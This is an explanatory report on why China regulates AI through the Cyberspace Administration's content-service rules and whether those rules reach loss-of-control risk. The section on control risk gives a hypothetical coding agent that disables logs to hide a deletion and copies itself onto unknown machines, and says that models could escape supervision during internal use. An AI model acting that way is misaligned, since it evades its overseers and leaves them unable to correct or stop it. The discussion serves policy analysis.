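# Why China regulates AI through content services and the Cyberspace Administration, and what this means for loss-of-control risk

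## The regulator, the kinds of rule and the risk in question

China has no single law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI through general statutes on cybersecurity and data, narrower rules on particular technologies, and technical standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, is behind most of the AI-specific rules. It began as an office for managing online content. Its rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated material, and they apply mainly to online services that companies offer to the public. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, notes that the National People's Congress, the legislature, put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft.

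The CAC's rules are the core of this regime but not all of it. The National Health Commission and the National Medical Products Administration regulate AI in health care, and the National Financial Regulatory Administration supervises it in banking and insurance. Vehicles also have their own policies. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, leaves out vehicles and medicine for that reason and covers only the CAC's rules on public-facing algorithms and generative AI.

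### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The CAC dates from May 2011, when the State Council, China's cabinet, set up the State Internet Information Office. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by Stanford's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, traces the office to the Communist Party's propaganda system. It sat inside the State Council Information Office, which was the government name for the Party's External Propaganda Office. The new office's job was to coordinate many agencies' efforts to clean up the internet, to manage online content and news, and to punish websites that broke the rules. Its first director was also a deputy head of the Party's Central Propaganda Department.

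In February 2014 a new Party leading group on cybersecurity, chaired by Xi Jinping, held its first meeting, and the internet office merged with that group's staff. Six months later, the State Council's one-sentence *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014) gave the reorganised office legal responsibility for managing online information content nationwide and for supervision and law enforcement in that field. *New office to regulate Internet content in China* (2014), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, linked the step to false reports and libel on Chinese social media. The office took its present English name that year but kept its Chinese one, so in Chinese the country's main AI regulator is still called the State Internet Information Office. Even with this mandate, the young agency struggled to rein in better-resourced bodies, including the Central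 Propaganda Department and the Ministry of Public Security, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

The CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) raised the leading group to a commission, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and gave it an office. That office and the CAC are one body, which a State Council notice of the same month described as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed directly under the Party's Central Committee. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023), from a website that follows China's legislature, still lists the CAC among the State Council's offices, with "same as" and the Party office's name beneath. The body generally uses its state name when it fines a company, and it issues policy documents under either name.

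Statutes have since widened the CAC's remit. The 2016 Cybersecurity Law made it the coordinator of cybersecurity work across agencies, and two 2021 laws gave it a similar role in data security and personal information. Content remained central to the remit. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) explains that the Cybersecurity Law consolidated the 2014 mandate by treating undesirable content as a cybersecurity risk in its own right. The CAC also has authority over the national computer emergency response centre and over TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which writes most of China's AI safety standards. One agency therefore writes the rules for online services, enforces them, and guides the committee that specifies the technical details.

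It is less clear how far the law constrains the CAC. In July 2021 the agency opened its first cybersecurity review, against the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi had raised US$4.4 billion on the New York stock exchange. The rules at the time did not clearly allow the CAC to review a foreign share sale. Eight days after opening the review, it published a draft amendment to cover such sales. More than a year later it fined DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. DigiChina also found that the CAC does not publish its internal structure, its budget or the annual transparency report that State Council regulations require of administrative agencies. DigiChina could not find any lawsuit against the CAC's central office. The legal texts are the best guide to what companies must routinely do, but they are less reliable as a guide to what the CAC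 could do if the leadership wanted it.

### Laws, rules and standards

Chinese authorities issue documents that differ greatly in legal force, and a document's title does not always show which kind it is. Both State Council regulations and lower-ranking ministry rules can be titled "Measures".

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone, agencies included | Cybersecurity Law (2016) |
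| Administrative regulation | State Council | Everyone, so far as it agrees with the laws | Measures on internet information services (2000) |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or agency, alone or with others | Persons and firms within that agency's field | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) |
| Policy opinion | Party bodies, the State Council or ministries | Guides officials; creates no enforceable duty for firms | Guiding opinions on algorithms (2021) |
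| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authority | Firms within its scope | Labelling of AI-generated content (GB 45438-2025) |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authority | Nobody by itself, though regulators use it as a benchmark | Most of TC260's AI standards |

The Legislation Law, a statute about law-making, sets the order of the top three. Under China Daily's English text of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a departmental rule must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, an agency may not use a rule to add to anyone's obligations or enlarge its own powers. When a matter falls to two or more departments, they must write the rule together or ask the State Council for a regulation. Rules from different departments rank equally, and the State Council decides between them if they conflict.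 It can also change or annul any rule it finds inappropriate.

The 2023 interim measures on generative AI, the CAC's main rule for chatbots, follow this pattern. The CAC adopted them at a meeting of its own office. Six other bodies agreed, including the ministries for industry, science and public security, and their heads signed alongside the CAC's director. Article 1 of the measures (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) lists the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress as their legal basis. A departmental rule on loss of control would need a similar basis. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law may provide one. Its new Article 20 calls for stronger risk prevention and security supervision in AI, although, according to the Legal 500, it sets no detailed duties for companies.

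There was some doubt about whether a Party body could issue departmental rules. The CAC has published its rules under that heading since 2017, but DigiChina pointed out in 2022 that the personal information law uses the term "CAC provisions" where other statutes would use "departmental rules". A 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law extended rule-making power to bodies "prescribed by law", which probably settled the question. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, which, like the CAC, is a Party office with a state name.

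Standards matter more than their low place in the table suggests. Firms must follow mandatory standards. The state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones, but regulators consult these when they judge whether a company has met a binding rule, so a firm that ignores them takes a risk. The national standards authority issued 27 AI-related standards in 2025. TC260 also publishes risk frameworks, which rank below recommended standards and are not binding.

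### Model, system and service

A chatbot on a phone has three layers that a rule might regulate. The model is the trained network at its core, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. When someone runs the model, a computer uses these weights to generate a likely continuation of a text. The system is the model together with the software around it, which includes standing instructions, filters that block certain answers, a memory of earlier conversations, and perhaps tools for searching the web, running code or sending messages. The service is the system as offered to users, with an app, accounts, terms of use and a company responsible for it.

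One model can be used in many systems, and not all of them are offered as services. Suppose the company that trained the chatbot's model also connects the model to the company's own software and lets it write and test code overnight. The company is now running an AI agent, a system that plans tasks and carries them out using tools, with little human direction. The agent and the chatbot use exactly the same model, but the public never uses the agent.

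Responsibility can divide along the same lines. The developer trains the model, and the service provider offers a product to users. Large technology firms often do both. But a developer may also publish the weights for anyone to download, and a small company may build its own chatbot on them. That company is then the provider and has the provider's duties, even if it knows little about how the model was made or why it behaves as it does.

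Article 2 of the 2023 measures applies them to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public within China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or apply the technology without offering such a service to that public. The word "apply" extends the exemption beyond research, to uses such as a company running a coding agent overnight. The CAC still has some reach over developers, because the 2022 rules on deep synthesis, the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, also impose duties on firms that give technical support to a provider.

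### Control risk

Control risk, or loss of control, is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot reliably correct or stop it. If a coding agent deletes the wrong folder but halts as soon as an engineer tells it to, it has malfunctioned, but its operators are still in control. They are losing control if the agent has also switched off the log that would have shown the deletion, or started copies of itself on machines that the engineer does not know about. Loss of control can range from an episode like this, which could be over within an hour and confined to one company, to a system that nobody can shut down.

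Harmful content and misuse are different problems from control risk. When a chatbot produces a libel or a banned political slogan, the damage comes from people reading it, and the provider can delete the text, add a filter or take the app offline. In misuse, the system follows the instructions of a user who wants to do harm, such as a fraudster who asks for convincing fake bank letters or a terrorist who asks for help with a pathogen. The system can refuse, and the police can look for the person. Control risk can arise without a reader or a malicious user. The measures against it concern the system itself, such as tests of what it can do, limits on what it can reach, monitoring, and a means of shutdown that works even if the system acts to prevent it.

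Official Chinese terms sometimes blur these distinctions. A 2025 TC260 risk framework warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) makes clear that this phrase refers to the worry that terrorists could learn from AI how to make such weapons, which is misuse. The framework treats the loss of human control over advanced AI systems separately. The Chinese word *anquan* is also ambiguous, meaning both "safety" and "security". The CAC requires some providers to complete a "security self-assessment". *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) notes that "safety" would be an equally good translation, so the name alone does not show which dangers a provider has to look for.

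Loss-of-control risk can arise well before a model is released. Developers commonly train models on practical tasks, in which the model runs code or uses other tools and is scored on the result. They then test what the model can do, often with more tools and some safeguards removed. Many also use it inside the company, where it may have access to source code, passwords and large numbers of computers. The model acts on real machines at each of these stages, so one that is capable enough and has picked up a habit of getting round obstacles could escape supervision before it has any outside users. Public release can increase the risk, since more people connect the model to more things, and a developer that has published the weights cannot recall them. But the risk depends on what the model can do and what it can reach, and the number of users is a poor guide to either. The CAC's filing and assessment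 duties, however, apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which is a test of their influence on people.

In September 2026, Wagner and Lindblad reported in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks. The regulator has thus shown interest in these risks, but it is harder to tell whether the existing rules give anyone the power to act on them. This section first asks why China regulated AI through rules for public content services, with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), in the lead. It then asks whether such rules can reach a risk that may appear in a system with no public users. The two questions are related. Sheehan, writing in 2023, called online content control the CAC's core competency and thought its lead might weaken as regulation moved on to other things.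 If the CAC leads because it knows how to police content, another agency could claim to know more about loss-of-control risk.

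## What the legal texts took from internet law

The CAC's AI rules draw on a September 2000 State Council regulation on websites and on two sets of CAC security-assessment rules from 2017 and 2018. They reuse four parts of these older texts: what activity is covered, what triggers a filing or assessment, who answers for breaches, and what the remedy is.

### Websites in 2000

The *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000), in DigiChina's English translation, define an internet information service as any activity that provides information to users through the internet. To operate lawfully, commercial services needed a licence and free ones had to file with the telecommunications authorities. The filing had to include details of the person responsible, the web address and the kind of service. If it was complete, the authorities issued a number, which the site had to show on its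 home page. Sites for news, publishing, education or health care first needed the consent of the agency in charge of that field.

The provider also had to guarantee that its information was lawful. Article 15 banned subversion, leaks of state secrets, rumours that disturb social order, pornography and libel, among other things. A provider that found such material on its site had to stop transmitting it at once, keep the records and report it. The authorities could cancel a commercial provider's licence or close a free site.

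The CAC did not exist in 2000. The ministry for the information industry and its provincial counterparts supervised internet services, while agencies for news, health, policing and other fields each oversaw content in their own area.

*New rules issued on ICPs*, a note on the regulation by the law firm CMS, reports that the drafts used the term "Internet content service" and that "information service" replaced it only in the final version. The firm could not tell why. The wider term was useful later because video feeds and chatbots provide information to users, even if nobody would call them websites or publishers.

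### The public-opinion trigger

The test of "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" goes back at least to the CAC's 2017 rules on new technology in online news. DigiChina's *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017) required a news provider to carry out its own security assessment before it introduced a technology or function with such attributes or capacity, or when a change in its users, functions or technology greatly altered them. Within ten working days of finishing, the provider had to ask the CAC or a provincial office for a second, official assessment, which the office had 45 working days to complete. If officials found a risk without adequate safeguards, the provider could not use the technology until it had fixed the problem. Article 2 linked the level of assessment to "information content security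 risks", so "security" here mainly meant content security.

In November 2018 the CAC extended the trigger from news to internet services in general. *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (Creemers 2018) translates the definition, which covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can incite people "to engage in specific activities". A messaging app qualifies because its users can form groups, but an online calculator does not, however many people use it. Under the 2018 rules, user numbers matter only when growth greatly changes a service's influence on opinion or its power to mobilise.

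A provider that meets the test must assess itself at launch, after a major technical change, after such growth in users, when the spread of illegal content shows that its safeguards are weak, or when officials order it. The provider checks its security staff, real-name registration, activity logs, handling of illegal posts, complaints system and arrangements for helping the CAC and the police. It sends its report to both agencies, which review it on paper and may demand a new assessment or inspect the company. These general rules do not include the separate official assessment that news providers had to request in 2017.

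The 2018 checklist includes "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". This refers to people organising through an online service, not to an AI system escaping its operators, although a search of Chinese law for "loss of control" might return it.

Creemers observed that the 2018 rules put no new limits on what people could post. The rules required companies to do more self-inspection but let them solve the same problem in different ways, so that the regulator could see what worked. This helps explain how the CAC could later apply the same procedure to AI without first deciding how a safe algorithm should work.

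### The same tools in the AI rules

The table follows the four parts from the 2000 regulation to the April 2026 measures on human-like AI.

| Text | What it covers | Trigger for filing or assessment | Who answers | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet services (2000) | Providing information to users online | Running any such service | Service provider | Removing banned content; fines; loss of licence; closure |
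| Security assessment (2018) | Services where the public can voice opinions or organise | Public-opinion trigger | Service provider | New assessment; inspection; public warning |
| Recommendation algorithms (2022) | Internet information services that use certain algorithms | Public-opinion trigger | Service provider | Correction; halt to updates; fine of up to 100,000 yuan |
| Deep synthesis (in force 2023) | Internet information services that use synthetic media | Public-opinion trigger; also some tools, such as face editing | Service provider and technical supporter | Halt to updates or new accounts; penalties under other laws |
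| Generative AI (2023) | Services that generate content for the public in China | Public-opinion trigger | Service provider, as producer of the content | Removal and retraining; correction; suspension |
| Labelling (2025) | AI-generated content on services under the three rules above | None of its own | Providers, platforms, app stores and users | Penalties under other laws |
| Human-like AI (2026) | Continuous emotional interaction with the public in China | Launch, major change, user numbers or security risk | Service provider, with checks by app stores | Correction; suspension; fine of up to 200,000 yuan |

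The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms keep the category of "internet information services" from 2000. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), covers the use of these algorithms "to provide Internet information services". Although the title mentions only recommendation, the first type of algorithm listed is one that generates or synthesises content. The CAC's rules therefore covered some text generators by March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. The deep synthesis rules use the same wording for synthetic media, and the version in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, includes programs that generate answers to questions.

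The filing procedure in the 2022 rules also resembles the one for websites. A provider that meets the public-opinion trigger submits its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and other details within ten working days of starting the service. If the papers are complete, the CAC issues a number within 30 working days, and the provider displays it on its site or app. The filing article does not require officials to find the algorithm safe before issuing the number, though the rules separately require a security assessment and let agencies carry out their own. For public generative AI, filing is in practice an approval required before launch, though the article does not indicate this.

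The rules on who is responsible have changed the most from the model of 2000. The deep synthesis rules extend filing to firms that give a provider technical support. 汉坤律师事务所 (2023), the law firm Han Kun, explained that firms supplying an underlying model or algorithm must therefore file, as well as those running the app. Article 15 of the same rules goes beyond the public-opinion trigger by requiring a security assessment based on what a tool can do. It covers tools that edit faces or voices, or that generate objects or scenes touching on national security. The dangers it addresses are still those of deceptive or damaging content.

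Under the 2023 generative AI measures, chatbot providers are responsible as "producers" of online content, including companies that offer a model through a programming interface. They are responsible for text that nobody at the company wrote and that the model generated in response to a user, whereas a website in 2000 was responsible for what it published and for illegal material it found on its pages. Providers must still stop, remove and report illegal output, but they must also take steps such as retraining the model to prevent a recurrence.

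The labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on some AI-generated material and hidden labels in its file metadata. They also make platforms and app stores responsible for some of the checking. The measures create no new class of service, and providers submit documents on their labelling during algorithm filing or security assessment.

Fines under the CAC's own rules are small. In 2000, an unlicensed commercial website could be fined up to one million yuan, or more if it had earned a lot. Breaching the 2022 algorithm rules carries a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, unless another law sets a higher penalty. The fine is lower because the algorithm rules have a lower legal rank. A State Council notice of 2021 generally caps fines that ministries create in their own rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan for harm to life, health or financial security. Suspension of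 a service is a more serious threat to a large company, but it applies only if the company is offering a service.

The legal texts are good evidence that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reused its tools, but much weaker evidence of its motive. The generative AI measures explicitly refer providers to the 2022 filing procedure, and the 2022 rules list the 2000 regulation as one of their legal bases. But an agency that already has a filing website, forms and trained staff can easily reuse them, whatever risk it has in mind. It may also cite an older regulation simply because a departmental rule needs a higher legal basis. The CAC listed the 2000 regulation among the legal bases for its December 2025 draft on human-like AI and left it out of the final list in April 2026, but kept algorithm filing in both versions. The omission does not by itself show that the agency's purpose changed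 in those four months. Studies of how officials made the rules are better evidence of motive.

### How the generative AI measures changed in 2023

The CAC published a draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023 and the final text in July. The final text relaxed much of the draft, including the two provisions that set the measures' scope.

Article 6 of *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) required every provider to submit a security assessment and file its algorithm before using generative AI to serve the public. Article 17 of the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (archived by AGORA, 2023), places these duties only on services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Other public services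 must still obey the rest of the measures but do not have to file under them.

Neither Article 17 nor the list of definitions at the end defines the phrase. The draft had named the 2018 assessment rules, but the final text refers only to "relevant state provisions", so providers have to look elsewhere to learn whether the article covers them. It is not obvious whether it covers a chatbot, which usually talks to one person at a time and gives that person no audience. A chatbot would have to qualify under the second half of the 2018 definition, as a service able to stir people to action. The final article also drops the draft's statement that both procedures must come before launch.

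The other change concerns development and private use. In the English version of the draft, the measures applied to "the research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as to public services. The final text added the exemption in Article 2 for organisations that "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". On the face of it, the CAC claimed authority over laboratories in the draft and gave it up in the final text.

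The draft's Chinese wording joins development, use and public service in one condition, so it could also be read as covering only the development or use of AI products to serve the public. On that reading, the draft already excluded private research, and the final text removed a doubt without narrowing the rules much. Whichever reading is right, lawyers at Han Kun welcomed the exclusion in the final text because it lightened the burden on developers and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI in their own offices.

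The exclusion applies only to these measures, so the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information still apply inside a laboratory. Once a company provides a public service, some duties also cover how it made the model. Article 7 covers the data used in pre-training, the first and longest stage, and Article 8 covers the people who label examples for the model. Suppose a company trains a model for a year, uses it only among its staff and then opens it to the public. The measures impose nothing during that year, but at launch the company becomes responsible for the data it used. If it never launches the model, it never has that responsibility under these measures. The consequences for a dangerous system in private use also depend on other rules.

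Elsewhere, the CAC also softened the draft's requirements and penalties. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no company could have promised of a language model. The final version calls for effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable. The draft also gave providers three months to stop a prohibited output from recurring, through retraining or similar means. The final version keeps the retraining but drops the deadline. It also removes the draft's fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, leaving fines to other laws. The strongest sanction under the measures themselves is now suspension of the service, whereas the draft also allowed termination.

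### Duties without a model in internet law

The CAC has also written duties that draw little on the 2000 regulation. Under the 2022 algorithm rules, users can turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a service has given them. If an algorithm greatly affects users' interests, the provider must give them an explanation. Companies may not use people's shopping habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Article 20 requires platforms that assign work by algorithm, for example to couriers, to respect workers' pay and rest when setting up those systems.

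Some of these additions may reflect the agencies that joined the CAC in issuing the rules. Webster noted that the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator were added as co-issuers between the draft and the final version. The market regulator probably influenced a new article against monopolistic behaviour. Rules can therefore keep the CAC's filing system and still serve purposes that have little to do with public opinion.

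The 2023 measures added duties on training data. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and work to make the data more accurate and diverse. If people label the data by hand, the provider must give them clear rules and training and check samples of their work. These duties govern more of how a company builds a model than rules on removing posts do, but they cover the data's quality and lawfulness, not the finished model's capabilities.

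The April 2026 measures on human-like AI go furthest from the original concern with banned content. They cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain a continuous emotional relationship with users, such as AI companions. They exclude customer service, office assistants and educational tools that involve no such relationship. A provider may not aim to replace a user's social life or control the user's mind. It must remind people who stay for more than two hours to watch their time, and must let them leave without trying to prolong the conversation. If a user shows clear signs of suicide or another threat to life, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

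These measures also change what triggers a security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued them with four other agencies. Under Article 22, a provider must assess its service when it launches it or adds a human-like function, when new technology changes it greatly, when it reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly users, or when it poses a possible risk to national security or the public interest. This list is close to the 2018 one, but the article does not mention public opinion or social mobilisation, so a service with no influence on public debate can now need an assessment because of its effect on individual users. The CAC can therefore base an assessment duty on another kind of harm, though here it has done so only for services to the public. Algorithm filing remains a separate duty under the 2022 rules, and the text leaves unclear whether its reference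 to those rules brings back the old public-opinion test for filing.

The law-firm analysis *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 et al., 2026) describes regulators' attention as widening from algorithms and content to effects on people's minds, behaviour and relationships. It cites a CAC draft on digital virtual humans as part of the same trend. The change is real, but in all these cases the harm still reaches people through their interactions with a service.

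The draft of the human-like measures went somewhat further than the final version towards regulating the system itself. It required security at the design stage and at later stages of a service's life, but the final version replaces design with deployment. The draft also named the prevention of "abuse and loss of control" as a general aim, though it attached no specific duty to it, and the final text omits the phrase. Both versions offer little evidence of concern about runaway AI, since the surrounding articles are about companions and their users.

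*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026) describes the final version as easier for industry overall but stricter on children. The CAC narrowed the scope and dropped a requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. But while the draft contained no fines of its own, the final measures allow up to 100,000 yuan for serious or uncorrected breaches. If a breach endangers people's life or health and harm results, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. The upper limit is the most that the 2021 notice normally allows.

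### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature's standing committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 is the law's first provision on AI. It commits the state to supporting research on AI theory and algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. Its second paragraph supports using AI to protect networks.

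Both paragraphs of Article 20 describe what the state will do, and neither sets a threshold, deadline or penalty for a developer. A company that trained a powerful model and never assessed it for dangerous behaviour would not breach the article by that alone. Other parts of the same law do place enforceable duties on companies. Network operators, for example, must keep certain logs for at least six months, and officials can punish them if they do not.

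The amendment's higher fines affect AI companies more immediately. In the most serious cases, a network operator that fails to stop the spread of banned content can now be fined up to 10 million yuan. Because violations of the generative AI measures are punished under the Cybersecurity Law, a chatbot provider can face far more than the small fines in the CAC's own rules.

Article 20 may matter more as a basis for future rules. It does not limit risk assessment to content or to services for the public. An agency seeking to regulate unreleased systems could argue that it was carrying out the legislature's call for stronger supervision. An opponent could reply that the article gives no agency a specific power and identifies no one who must comply, so a rule with new duties would add to the law instead of implementing it. The State Council could settle such a dispute, or avoid it by issuing its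 own regulation. The human-like AI measures, which the CAC issued three months after Article 20 took effect, do not show whether the article can support rules on unreleased systems, because they apply only to services for the public. They list the Cybersecurity Law among their legal bases, but the 2022 rules also did so, before the article existed.

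## What studies of rule-making say about why the CAC led

Two studies by Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment give the fullest account of how the CAC's AI rules came about. The 2023 study describes how Chinese officials make such rules in general. The 2024 study traces the rules on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis from the first public complaints to the final texts. Together they explain well why online algorithms became a target, but less clearly why the CAC wrote the rules when several other agencies were interested.

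### Tracing finished rules backwards

Sheehan starts with the finished text of a rule, breaks it into terms, concepts and requirements, and traces where each came from. Unusual terms are the most useful. For example, state newspapers rarely used "algorithmic recommendation" before late 2016, so he could find out when they took it up and what was worrying them at the time.

He arranges the results in four layers, which he calls a "policy funnel". The first is a change in the real world, such as a popular new product, which creates a problem and limits what officials can do about it. The second is Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology, which shape whether officials see a problem and how they understand it. In the third, the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue about remedies. In the fourth, Party and state agencies draft the rule and bargain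 over it. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

In the 2023 study, Sheehan places most of the work on AI rules in the last two layers. Xi said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, but he seems to have left the details to others. State media often describe him as directing policy in other fields, but they did not do so for the AI rules. The rules also lack the uncompromising approach that Sheehan associates with Xi's interventions.

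Most of the drafting took place in private, and this kind of evidence about it has limits. Sheehan uses the number of times state newspapers mention a term as a rough measure of the Party's interest in it. Such counts can show when attention rose, but not who inside the government was pressing for action. For some steps he also spoke to people who had advised on the drafts, but they may overrate the influences they saw.

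The choice of cases matters even more here because Sheehan set out to study rules that the CAC had drafted. The CAC's central role in those rules therefore reflects how they were selected and can't count as a finding. To show that the CAC leads on AI in general, a researcher would also have to trace rules written by other agencies and proposals that were never adopted.

### A news app, swapped faces and couriers

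In 2012 ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok, launched Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm to choose stories for each user. By 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December, ByteDance's founder told the business magazine *Caijing* that the company should not try to instil values in its users and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, soon replied in an editorial that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website published attacks on recommendation algorithms, and Toutiao in particular, on three consecutive days.

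The CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block new downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The National Radio and Television Administration, the broadcasting regulator, also summoned the company and permanently banned another of its apps, a joke-sharing app. Officials complained about vulgar content and misleading medical advertisements, among other things, but Sheehan thinks their most important complaint was that an algorithm now decided which stories people saw. With newspapers and websites, the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for that decision.

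The deep synthesis rules began with face-swapping. In February 2019 an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced one actress's face with another's. The clip spread widely, and within two days he had removed it and apologised. In April a subcommittee of the legislature announced an amendment to the civil code against faking a person's likeness with information technology, explaining that "some ministries" had raised the problem. In August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its launch. In November the CAC, with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator, issued rules on online audio and video that banned the use of deep learning to make fake news and required labels on fabricated recordings.

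Sheehan writes that worry about online content originally prompted both sets of rules. But by his account, the face-swap affair was at first mainly about privacy and people's rights over their own image. There was also concern about political disinformation, partly because Chinese newspapers were reporting American research on deepfakes.

Companies influenced what the rules were called. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large media business, published a report on AI-generated content. The institute argued that "deepfake" was unscientific and gave a useful technology a bad reputation, and it proposed "deep synthesis" instead. State media had never used the new term before then. The Party's Central Committee still used "deepfake" in December 2020, but the CAC's draft rules of January 2022 used Tencent's term throughout.

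Sheehan could not establish how the term got into the draft. Tencent may have lobbied for it directly, or officials may have picked it up from policy debates. Tencent's report had described many harmless uses, such as generating text and improving images, and the CAC's definition covered these too. A campaign to make the rules sound milder may therefore have helped to make them broader than Tencent wanted, although the CAC may have planned a broad scope anyway.

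The protection for couriers in the 2022 algorithm rules has the clearest origin. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", an article based partly on years of research by Chinese sociologists. It described how two companies with 98 per cent of the food-delivery market used algorithms that set delivery times so short that couriers ran red lights, and some died. The article caused a public outcry, which state media joined. In July 2021 the CAC and the market regulator led seven agencies in issuing guidance on couriers' rights, and a month later the CAC put similar duties into its draft algorithm rules. People who advised on the draft told Sheehan that the article was the reason. Officials were less receptive to couriers who organised themselves, and police often detained strike leaders.

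### Why the CAC and not another agency

Fear of losing control over online information largely explains why China started with news feeds and fake videos. These were not prominent in the international debate, so they were an odd place to start for a country that wanted to lead the world in AI regulation, but they make sense if the government's first concern was what people read and watch. The legal scholar Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that this fear was the major driver. *State, Society, and Market* objects that foreign scholars tend to interpret anything China does as serving the Party and its leaders. The courier provisions partly support that objection, because they have little to do with political control.

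But this fear does not explain why the CAC led, since other bodies could also have claimed the subject. The broadcasting regulator was also angry with ByteDance and imposed the harsher penalty, and the Central Propaganda Department had been managing public opinion for far longer.

The CAC had a stronger legal claim because of its 2014 mandate over online content. It also took over online news from the State Council Information Office, according to a Xinhua report that the China Media Project quotes. Zhang sees "path dependence" in how the CAC then reused its procedures from one set of rules to the next.

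The CAC's tools are a weaker explanation for the first AI rules than for the later ones. The industry ministry's predecessor ran China's early filing systems for websites. The CAC set up its first filing system in 2019, for blockchain services, and had to build the algorithm registry after the 2022 rules called for it. The idea for the registry may not have come from content control either. Sheehan traced the earliest public proposal to 2016, after a student had died following bogus medical treatment found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The legal scholar Liu Deliang argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether Baidu had altered its results for money. During the CAC's consultations, an expert pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

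Technical expertise does not explain why the CAC led either. When its officials met ByteDance to discuss the company's filings, they reportedly knew so little about algorithms that the company's staff had to use metaphors. The CAC made up for this by consulting outsiders, sometimes more than a hundred on a single rule, and some of them drafted parts of the text. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the detection of illegal content. A think tank under the industry ministry led that committee. The CAC could therefore draw on expertise from the ministry, a potential rival, and still be in charge of writing the rules. A lack of technical staff might not stop it from writing rules on loss-of-control risk in the same way.

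Speed helps to explain why China used departmental rules. A national law needs the legislature's approval and can take years, while an agency can issue a rule within months and correct it with another. The CAC published its draft rule on generative AI 132 days after ChatGPT's release, and the final text 64 days after public comments closed (Brussee 2026, *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China’s Cyber Governance*). China had regulated the internet similarly, issuing narrow rules for years before the Cybersecurity Law. But the industry, science and police ministries can also issue departmental rules, so speed alone does not explain why the CAC led.

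Rivalry between agencies is harder to observe, but it probably mattered a good deal. Sheehan credits the CAC with "policy entrepreneurship". Between 2017 and 2020 it made itself the main regulator for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and got both onto a long list of legal tasks that the Central Committee issued in December 2020. This gave it the leadership's backing to write the rules. Other agencies commented on its drafts, and some signed the final versions. The CAC's position in the Party also helped because, as The Diplomat notes, it gives the agency more political weight than an ordinary ministry. This account fits the timing better than the others, but Sheehan inferred the CAC's success from public documents and did not see the competing requests.

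The timing is also partly explained by a wider campaign from late 2020 to 2022, in which many Chinese agencies punished large technology companies. Zhang argues that officials in such campaigns issue new rules and act quickly to show loyalty to the leadership. The CAC drafted its algorithm rules in the middle of this campaign, which may explain why they also covered prices and competition, subjects in which an internet censor had no obvious interest.

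### How far the CAC dominates other agencies

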